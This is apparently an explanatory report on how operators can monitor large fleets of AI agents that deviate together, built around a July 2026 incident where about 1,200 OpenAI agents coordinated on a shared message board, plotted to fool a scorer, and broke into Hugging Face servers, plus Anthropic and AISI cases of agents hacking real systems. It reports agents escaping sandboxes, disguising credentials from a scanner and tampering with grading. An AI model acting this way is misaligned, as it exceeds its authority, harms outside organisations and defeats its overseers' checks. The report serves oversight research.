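# Runaway AI systems: how a laboratory can monitor many autonomous agents that depart from their instructions at once

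## What a fleet of AI agents is and what it means for it to run away

An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a set of accounts, that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next, whereas an agent told to repair a program opens the files, changes some code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass or its budget runs out. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (October 2025), summarizes the abilities this takes as planning, using tools, and working autonomously towards a goal over an extended period.

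An operator is the organisation responsible for running a group of agents, including the people in it who can stop them. Its fleet is all the agents or machines it runs at the same time, whether or not it intends them to interact. A person can follow a single agent by reading along, but nobody can do this for thirty thousand. The agents in a fleet can also go wrong together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and that some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

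Laboratories adopted agents in stages. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes those stages inside the company. From 2023, employees copied short pieces of code from a chatbot. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited code themselves, sometimes entire files. By mid-2026, agents also ran the code and delegated hours of work to other agents.

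Agents also began to work unattended for longer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a turn is the time the agent works before it hands control back to the user. Anthropic found that fewer than one turn in a thousand lasted 25 minutes in late September 2025, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses a model built to work for much longer, with actions that may take hours, days or even weeks.

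### How a laboratory comes to run thousands at once

Once a laboratory has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers can support. Each copy that receives a task and a set of tools is an agent. Training, evaluation and the laboratory's own research and engineering all require many agents.

Much of the training of current models is practice. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the higher scores more likely. When the task requires tools, each attempt is an agent run. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these runs take place in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute the agent's actions and restrict what those actions can reach. OpenAI switches off internet access for some tasks, but agents still need software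 packages. At the time of the incident, OpenAI let them fetch these from a package store that it hosted internally. Such a store is a shared service, a system that many agents can reach even when the operator keeps them apart from each other.

An evaluation uses the same machinery to find out what a finished or half-finished model can do. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began experiments with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. Wijk and colleagues report that the experiments used tens of thousands of agents, running on several different models. Because there were far more agents than tasks, many agents were working on the same task at the same time.

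The third use is ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and where the computing power goes. Anthropic supplied its own figures. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Its agents took more than a billion decisions that month, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If both figures cover the same agents, each took a decision roughly every 80 seconds, day and night.

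In August, Anthropic's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to the company's *Research acceleration*. Some of OpenAI's agents already monitor the training of new models. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users.

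These numbers should not be added together or ranked against each other. The ExploitGym figure counts launches, and OpenAI started further batches on July 10 and 11, so it does not show how many agents were running at any one time. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 does show this, but for only one platform. All the figures come from the companies' own records. They still support a rough estimate that a leading laboratory ran tens of thousands of agents in 2026.

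### Working apart, working together, and machines with bodies

What counts as normal behaviour depends on how the operator has arranged its agents. In most of its training and evaluation settings, OpenAI intends each agent to work alone. This is sensible because a score then measures one agent's own work, and a fault in one sandbox stays there. But agents in separate sandboxes may still run on the same model, face the same faulty task or use the same service, and separating them does not change the first two.

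In a smaller share of runs, OpenAI gives its agents a collaboration tool that lets one agent delegate parts of its task to others and communicate with them. Messages between these agents are routine, so the operator has to judge their content. In runs where OpenAI intends to keep agents isolated, any contact between them is a breach regardless of its content, and the operator can treat it as a warning.

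Self-driving taxis, or robotaxis, are a physical example of a fleet. Today Headline's *AI keeps getting more powerful, making it harder to judge* reproduces a 2025 talk in which Russell Wald of Stanford University said that Waymo, an American operator, was providing over 150,000 rides a week. That figure is now old. Baidu's Apollo Go was by then serving numerous Chinese cities. One operator's cars have no joint task and don't need to communicate with each other, but they share driving software, so one bad update can affect many of them at about the same time. An operator can stop a software agent by closing its process, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction becomes an obstacle.

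### Script, deviation, joint deviation and runaway

An agent's script is its assigned task and the limits on how it may do that task. A courier's script might be to deliver forty parcels by six o'clock and stay on public roads.

In practice, an agent's instructions are often messy. OpenAI's long-running model was working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published on GitHub. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up on that part of the job.

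A deviation is any behaviour that departs from an agent's instructions, whatever its cause and whether or not it does harm. A courier who leaves his assigned route to cut across a private garden has deviated, whether he misread the map or was in a hurry. The definition leaves out the cause because an operator sees the behaviour first and learns why it happened later, if at all.

Joint deviation occurs when several agents deviate in the same period and their deviations are linked. Suppose forty couriers drive through the same garden one morning. If they did so because a new map shows a road there, without having spoken to each other, the map is a common cause. If one courier found the shortcut and mentioned it to a colleague, who tried it and passed it on, the deviation spread by contagion, meaning that the output of one agent changed what another did. If the couriers agreed on the route beforehand,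 they coordinated. Two couriers who break different rules on the same day for unrelated reasons have not deviated jointly, and some coincidences like this are to be expected in a fleet of 30,000.

One agent can influence another without any conversation between them, even when they have different operators. Participants in the training contest saw the post on GitHub before OpenAI closed it, and six later record entries cite it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company, Prime Intellect, was testing on the contest. Opus broke no rule by building on published work and crediting it, but that work was the unauthorised output of another company's agent.

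"Runaway" is a looser word. A fleet runs away when a joint deviation continues or grows and the operator has not stopped it, either because nobody has noticed or because attempts to stop it have so far failed. At the courier firm, the dispatcher first hears of the garden from an angry caller at noon. By then the shortcut has spread to every van, and half the drivers have muted their phones.

### From a harmless deviation to loss of control

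Most deviations are small. After strengthening its safeguards, OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-running model had earlier misbehaved, and it rated every unwanted action that the new safeguards missed as low severity. In one case, the agent started a second coding session with looser permissions than the job required. In another, every command on the machine was hanging, and the agent tried to end all the processes it had permission to end, but its command timed out before it ran. The second deviation was harmless only because of the timeout, so it may not belong in the same class as the first. An operator that grades incidents by their outcome will tend to underrate such cases.

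The GitHub post is further along on this scale, because the agent crossed a security boundary and published internal results. OpenAI closed the post quickly. After this and similar incidents, it paused internal use of the model, rebuilt the safeguards and restored access to a limited group. OpenAI could stop the system throughout, but other contestants had already read the results, which shows that an operator cannot always reverse a deviation it can stop.

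Official definitions of loss of control differ. Here it means that the operator cannot reliably direct, limit or stop its systems in time to prevent serious harm, however many agents are involved. If ten thousand agents misread the same instruction and one command will halt them all, they are a runaway until someone gives it, but the operator has not lost control if it can still give the command before serious harm occurs. A single agent that no such command can reach could be enough for a loss of control. The words "in time" matter most in practice, because a working off switch does not help an operator that learns of the problem after the damage. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" showing that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible.

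### Trajectories, monitors and their errors

An operator relies on records to tell which of these states the fleet is in. The basic record is the trajectory, which contains all the instructions, reasoning, actions and results from one agent's run. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators have to examine the whole trajectory and not just the final outcome, because an agent with tools may have reached a correct result by a shortcut.

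Single actions can mislead in the same way. In one case from OpenAI, an agent tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it recognised a login credential, and the agent then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a reviewer would have needed to see the whole sequence to tell what the agent was trying to do.

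The chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, is often the most revealing part of a trajectory. During training, an OpenAI agent assigned to recreate a software package copied the original into its submission instead. It wrote in its chain of thought, "Could there be a grading integrity issue: We exfiltrated package, but allowed?" and then went ahead.

A monitor is a person, program or AI model that examines such records and raises alerts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, that language models now commonly do this work alongside conventional security tools, reviewing an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. According to Mint, an automated check at Anthropic screens every action before the agent executes it, usually within seconds, while a separate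 system reviews the records afterwards and also looks for behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

A monitor can miss a real deviation or flag harmless activity by mistake. Recall is the share of real deviations that it flags, so a monitor that catches 90 of 100 deviations has a recall of 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags. In a large fleet, even a very low rate can produce many false alarms. One false alarm in every 10,000 harmless decisions would produce about 100,000 alerts from a billion decisions.

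Calculating recall or the false-alarm rate requires more than a count of alerts. Soni reports that Anthropic's screening blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, which comes to at least 21,000 blocked decisions that month. To calculate recall, one would also need to know how many deviations the screening did not block, and for the false-alarm rate, how many of the blocked decisions were harmless.

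## The July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents acted together

The best documented case so far of agents departing from their instructions together ended in the attack on Hugging Face. A technical report by OpenAI and an investigation by Wijk and colleagues, both published on August 26, 2026, describe it in detail. Two of the investigators work at METR, which tests what AI models can do, and one works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 trajectories, mostly by having AI agents read them. Both accounts rest on OpenAI's data and largely agree on what happened, but they describe the motive differently.

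### From a missing file to a message board

The first messages date from training. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, and the agents were often cut off from the internet and from each other. They all used the same login for the internal package store.

On May 12, an agent needed a protein database file it could not obtain. It left a note in the store asking any agent that found the file to upload it, although it judged in its chain of thought that an answer was unlikely. Starting the next day, other agents found notes like this one and added their own requests, and the notes became a message board. The shared login let agents write files to the store as well as fetch packages from it, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

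The break-ins began within two weeks. By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them use the store as a relay to the internet, relying partly on what others had posted. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store. Over the following week they ran their own commands on it and shared results and passwords on the board. Late on July 4, their traffic brought the store down. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days, which erased the board. The leaders who handled the outage did not know the board existed. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

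According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the later attack had trained during the weeks when the first board was in use, so its agents may have learned the habit in training and kept it after the messages were erased.

### The second board

Agents regained internet access just after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC). That afternoon, one of them discovered that it could create folders in the rebuilt store. Its ExploitGym task was impossible because the software flaw it had to exploit could not reveal the hidden string, which the benchmark calls a flag. The agent worked this out after about seven hours. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the same store, and at about 23:00 it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas.

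Other agents had opened a different board about five hours earlier, but the new one soon overtook it. Three hours after the first post, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in these experiments never used the board.

At first, most of the messages came from agents helping each other reach valid solutions. This already departed from OpenAI's intention that they work alone, but it was not yet an attempt to cheat. Within an hour of the first post, however, one agent suggested that they could calculate their flags from published information without exploiting anything, and another later confirmed that this worked.

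The agents could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score, but they kept looking for a way to make the flags appear legitimate. Some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also read their trajectories and reject any flag that an agent had not captured through the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI acknowledges that nothing the agents did afterwards improved their scores.

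Because of this mistaken belief, the agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag. They expected the scorer to find the flag in its trajectory and disqualify it. By July 10, most messages were about ways to deceive the scorer.

### How the group divided its work

On the morning of July 9, about ten hours after the first post, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, so it could work for longer before its run ended. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it became the most active coordinator of the following days. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it wrote in its chain of thought. It directed agents towards swapping the software they had to attack for an easier version, altering the records of their own actions, and tampering with the scoring.

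Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and had fallen to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators were busier. The agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. The researchers picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work traceable to the coordinator.

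Few of the messages were orders. The researchers sorted the messages from July 7 to 13 by type. About 37,000 offered information or ideas, about 19,000 were questions or requests, and only about 3,800 dealt with coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait. The agents also exchanged more than 5,000 files, many of them compressed archives that they had split into hundreds of pieces to fit the length limit on folder names.

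To avoid disrupting each other's work, the agents adopted a few conventions. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and an "owner" was the one agent in charge of a shared resource. In one case, a team had placed a modified program in the store, and only the program's owner was supposed to change it. The program disappeared and the owner did not answer. Another agent on the team checked how a colleague had handled a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded a backup when no veto arrived. The owner later returned and thanked the agent for taking over.

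The conventions often failed. One agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and then went ahead. During the attack on Hugging Face, another agent complained that a fellow agent had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking the queue. Nothing enforced a HOLD, so it worked only when the agents that read it chose to comply.

Agents copied new habits from one another. Early on July 10, an agent found the top level of the board too crowded and created a folder as its personal inbox. About eight hours later, another agent set up its own inbox, and within seven minutes a third had inspected it and copied the idea. By the end of July 13, agents had sent over 19,000 messages through such inboxes.

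Any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Agents responded by digitally signing important messages, so that readers could check whether different messages came from the same agent. Nineteen agents signed 429 messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

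### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. For example, to learn whether the store would load one of the easier programs, an agent had to crash the program it was supposed to attack. If the easier program did not load, the agent could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail.

The coordinator assigned some long-running agents to find volunteers for this work. These recruiters approached agents with little budget left and argued that a poisoned agent had no score to lose, while the result could help hundreds of others. One recruit promised to take part, then tried to postpone the test by two hours. The recruiter pressed it to keep its promise, and it apparently went through with the test.

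On July 9, an agent tried to force its own sandbox to restart after another agent urged it to. It announced the method, said it would report back, and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded that it was permanently lost and warned everyone not to repeat the test. The agent's trajectory does end shortly after the attempt.

The scorer posed a different difficulty because it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Agents left behind small programs that would post to the board when the scorer started. Most attempts on July 10 failed. Early on July 11, a volunteer that had received suggestions and files from a dozen or more others sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. An agent working alone could not have obtained this, because it would no longer have been running to read the result.

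The agent that first proposed these programs deleted the one it had prepared for its own run minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

In their chains of thought, some of the volunteers described their choice as altruistic. The trajectories show that they accepted a risk with no expected gain for their own score, but they may have done so simply because training had rewarded collaboration. By July 13 the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer it imagined, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

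### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of this search for information about the scorer. On July 9, the founder of the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained AI agents' attempts at a similar benchmark and asked whether anyone had login details. The same morning, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. The application gave them easier access to the internet and later served as a base for the attack.

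On the morning of July 10, an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention only two. For the rest of the day, agents also used more ordinary methods. They requested access to private datasets, which they received in a few cases, and tried to create new accounts, apparently without success.

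At about 04:40 on July 11, the agent that had found the credentials uploaded a specially prepared dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return internal data. Another agent repeated the method and posted it on the board. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join, and the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

Around 16:00, one agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It became one of the main coordinators of the attack and assigned others to separate "lanes". The earlier coordinator played a smaller part. It sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs they had to attack in ExploitGym, and it seemed to lose interest when they found none.

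From this first server, the agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face machines in less than 13 hours. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging platform.

The largest wave ended at about 01:30 on July 12, when many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know the cause, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs. The remaining agents continued for another day and copied source code in the early hours of July 13, before Hugging Face locked them out. Activity against OpenAI's own systems continued until July 19, when the company began to shut down the evaluation.

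### Who joined and who declined

About 700 agents took part in the attack, a little over half of those that used the board. That proportion understates how readily agents joined, because some runs had ended before July 11. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began, over 90% (at least 480) joined quickly, although some may have contributed only briefly before moving on.

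The agents did not join the attack in the belief that it was part of the test. In the trajectories that Wijk and colleagues sampled for this question, agents often wrote that the activity was unintended. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

A message from one agent could overcome another's doubt. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. A second agent, which had no more authority over Hugging Face than the first, then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and proceeded.

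Some agents declined to take part. One recognised the uploaded datasets as malicious and decided to stay away. Another read that others were gaining control of Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Neither account gives a total for such refusals. The agents among the 533 that did not join cannot all be counted as refusals, because some may have been busy with other work.

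Other agents took part in the attack but ruled out some actions. One decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using the stolen credentials. Another had found access to an email account and asked the board whether it could write politely to the owner of a restricted dataset. A third agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. That agent posted under the same name as the one that had found the first credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

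No agent is known to have alerted a human, although a search of all the trajectories found between three and six that considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to reach anyone. One agent found a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it addressed the call to the message board.

### Which models took part, and what they wanted

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out a small contribution from other models. Sol's share was somewhat larger on the board as a whole, with 122 of the 1,196 trajectories (about 10%) in the main set from agents that had used the board.

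OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It did not intend to release the model, and only a few employees used it. The model is comparable in scale to Sol, so size alone does not explain its dominance. The 95% also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model, so it does not measure how likely each model was to attack.

Sol played a small part. One Sol agent used the same method to run commands on another Hugging Face server, and another copied some private data into a public dataset. OpenAI ran these evaluations without the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity in its commercial products.

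To reconstruct why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
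| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the classifier labeled about 60% of agents as trying to understand or reach the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or other agents' trajectories. These figures are rough. The researchers did not check the classifications in detail, and their analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

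OpenAI's technical report instead states that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and it treats Hugging Face as a place where they tried to steal answers. Platformer's July newsletter column *A big week for AI denialism* had already described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to a benchmark.

The table partly supports this reading, since 89 of the 100 agents were interested in solutions or in earlier attempts. But interest in solutions is hard to separate from interest in the scorer, because an agent might want another agent's trajectory either to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. Many agents were also confident that their task had no valid solution and already knew how to calculate the flag, so the scorer is the more convincing motive for them. OpenAI's blog post supports this, since it describes agents that kept attacking Hugging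 Face days after they had found the correct flag.

If the agents had only been trying to get answers, OpenAI could have removed much of the incentive by protecting the answers better. But explaining how the scoring worked might have helped more with an agent that already had its flag.

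## How several systems come to deviate at the same time

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on the same model, many had a task that no agent could solve as intended, and all could read the same message board. Each of these shared conditions needs a different remedy. For example, if an operator repairs a faulty task, agents can still act on messages that are already circulating.

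Agents can deviate in the same period in four ways. An operator has to rule out coincidence, which is not joint deviation, before looking for a link between the deviations.

| Route | What starts it | What links the agents | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | A separate cause for each agent | Nothing | Scattered deviations with no shared condition |
| Common cause | A condition that many agents meet, such as a faulty task or a tendency of their model | The condition | Deviations concentrated among the agents that met the condition, even without contact |
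| Contagion | One agent's output | A channel from earlier agents to later ones | A fixed order, in which each agent reads or uses the output before it deviates |
| Coordination | Agents that need something from each other and can reply | Requests, promises and divided work | Messages in both directions, and different actions that fit together |

### Coincidence

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of deviating on a given day. On average, one agent deviates per day. No agents deviate on about 37% of days, exactly one deviates on another 37%, and two or more deviate on the remaining 26%. Two deviations on the same day are therefore no sign that they are linked.

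Ten would be. The probability that at least ten agents deviate on the same day is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(1000 − k), summed from k = 10 to k = 1000,

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of 1,000. The result is about 0.00000011, or once in nine million days, which is roughly 25,000 years. The threshold depends on the size of the fleet. With 30,000 agents and the same probability, 30 would deviate on an average day, and a day with only ten would be unusually quiet.

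Reports of deviations can also cluster when the deviations are spread over time. OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, 2026, and Anthropic disclosed three on July 30. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a second testing organisation reported more cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic had started its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the earliest case it eventually found dated from January.

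### What a shared condition does to the odds

Now suppose that the same 1,000 agents deviate only on the 1% of days when they all meet a shared condition, such as a broken task, and that each agent then has a 10% probability of deviating. The average rate per agent is still 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. On those days, however, about 100 agents deviate, and almost never fewer than ten. Ten or more agents therefore deviate together on about 1% of days, roughly 90,000 times as often as they would by coincidence.

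An operator that knew only the average rate could not tell these two fleets apart. The first fleet has at least one deviation on most days, while the second typically has none for months and then about a hundred at once. The operator of the second fleet also learns more from a single deviation, which shows that the shared condition is present and that the probability for every other agent has risen from 0.1% to 10%. In the first fleet, where the agents are independent, that probability stays at 0.1% after a deviation.

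Real fleets fall in between, because agents also deviate on ordinary days and a shared condition seldom reaches all of them. The 10% is an assumption, and some incidents and experiments from 2026 suggest that the true figure can be much higher.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases that come close to a pure common cause, because each agent worked alone. In the tests, a model had to break into a machine and retrieve a flag. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

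Four of the six were runs of the same test, in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. The runs had no contact with each other, but in each one the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online and broke into it. It extracted login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on.

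The fault occurred in about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. The rate was presumably far higher for the test with the ambiguous name, since that test accounts for two thirds of the cases.

The remaining two runs involved other models and tests. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model that could not reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. All seven took place in tests from the same supplier, with the internet connection open by mistake. Despite this shared cause, they were spread over months and were not all part of one sudden event.

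At first, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had received false information about their surroundings. It later attributed more to the models themselves. To separate the two influences, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in its trajectory and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

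The researchers also showed individual results from the trajectory to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning during the task was biased towards continuing. The open connection gave the agent an opportunity, but the bias came from the model, so other agents running on the same model may share it.

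Opus 4.7 responded differently, going ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented some of its four break-ins, but they might have made little difference to Mythos 5.

A single run can also misrepresent how a model usually behaves. The internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, but it continued in most reruns. Anthropic also built a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. At those rates, if 1,000 agents met such a condition at once, about 800 or 300 would deviate, compared with 100 in the calculation above. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts behaviour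 on real systems.

### Different models in the same tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers seven models on the same two simulated networks, so the models can be compared. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used several invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

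Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5 and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 21% of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 3% of the 35 Sol runs. None of the 44 runs on the other five models produced such actions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in these tests and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, so internet access alone does not explain the difference between the models.

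Faulty instructions also contributed. In a number of runs, the prompt wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. But agents also exceeded that scope in some runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

The runs were not fully independent either. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained campaign. An agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. The 21% for Mythos 5 therefore reflects both the model's own tendency and the influence of earlier runs on later ones.

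### Impossible tasks and trained habits at OpenAI

The July attack combined a common cause with contact between agents. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

Time may explain part of this gap. An agent with an impossible task keeps working after others have submitted their answers and stopped, so it has longer to come across the board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning effort were more likely to take part, and it had given some agents far larger budgets than its commercial products offer. The published figures do not separate the effect of an impossible task from that of a long run.

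The number of impossible tasks is also uncertain. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that an agent cannot exploit 30–40% of the programs through the intended flaw. That would be about 270 tasks or more, but no model has solved 198. Either the estimate is too high, or agents have sometimes reached a correct flag by another route.

Impossible tasks had already led agents to deviate during training. On May 8, four days before the first note in the package store, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, but OpenAI had cut off its internet access. The agent tried to reach the internet through the store, failed, and left a file there by accident.

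A few days later, two agents in the same training experiment needed the same missing database file. One left the note that started the first message board. The other used a login token, which a user had exposed online, to search Hugging Face for the file. OpenAI mentions no contact between the two. The same cause can therefore lead to quite different behaviour, so an operator that searches only for identical actions might not connect the cases.

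Training can spread one agent's workaround to later agents that run on the same model. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a specified time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time and received a reward. Training reinforces rewarded behavior, so every later agent on the model starts with the changed tendency. Thousands of agents can therefore deviate for the same reason without ever having had contact with the first.

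OpenAI looked for such changes in the chains of thought from a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. Agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks over the part of the run that OpenAI examined. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, so an operator that tracked only the total would have missed a sharp rise in serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share.

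These are trends within a single training run, and OpenAI looked for them only after the attack, so they do not establish that training caused it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed it to earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the July attack, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It had misbehaved less before this training.

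The difference suggests that flawed training tasks can make a model willing to cause harm to succeed. The experiment was artificial, since another language model simulated the results of every action and the researchers chose environments because they rewarded cheating. But such flaws also occur in ordinary training. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for faults ranging from rewards for cheating to broken tasks.

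A habit can also spread to largely unrelated tasks. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training because the model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had picked up from tasks that did. Other tendencies are harder to trace. Anthropic found no single origin for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, and its training runs did not make such reasoning more frequent.

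Shared instructions can also affect a whole fleet. OpenAI normally evaluates research models with short, generic prompts. In preliminary experiments, it instead used the prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, which encourage an agent to stay within bounds. With this setup, attempts to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of their earlier level. OpenAI could therefore have reduced the risk for every agent at once without changing the model or the impossible tasks.

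### Contagion and the reproduction number

How far contagion goes depends on the reproduction number, R, which epidemiologists use for infections. Here it is the average number of further deviations that each deviating agent causes:

R = number of agents reached × share of those agents that follow.

Suppose each deviating agent reaches 20 others and 10% of those follow it. Each deviating agent then causes R = 20 × 0.10 = 2 new deviations, so ten deviating agents lead to 20 more, then 40, then 80. Round n produces 10 × R^n new deviations, so the number in the tenth round depends heavily on the share of agents that follow.

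| Share that follow | R | New deviations in the tenth round | Total, including the first ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | 1 | 46 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 10 | 110 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 62 | 322 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 10,240 | 20,470 |

The deviation dies out when R is below 1, because each round is smaller than the one before. When R is above 1, the rounds grow until few agents remain that could still join. The difference between 4% and 6% determines whether the deviation grows or fades, but an operator would struggle to notice it by reading a handful of conversations.

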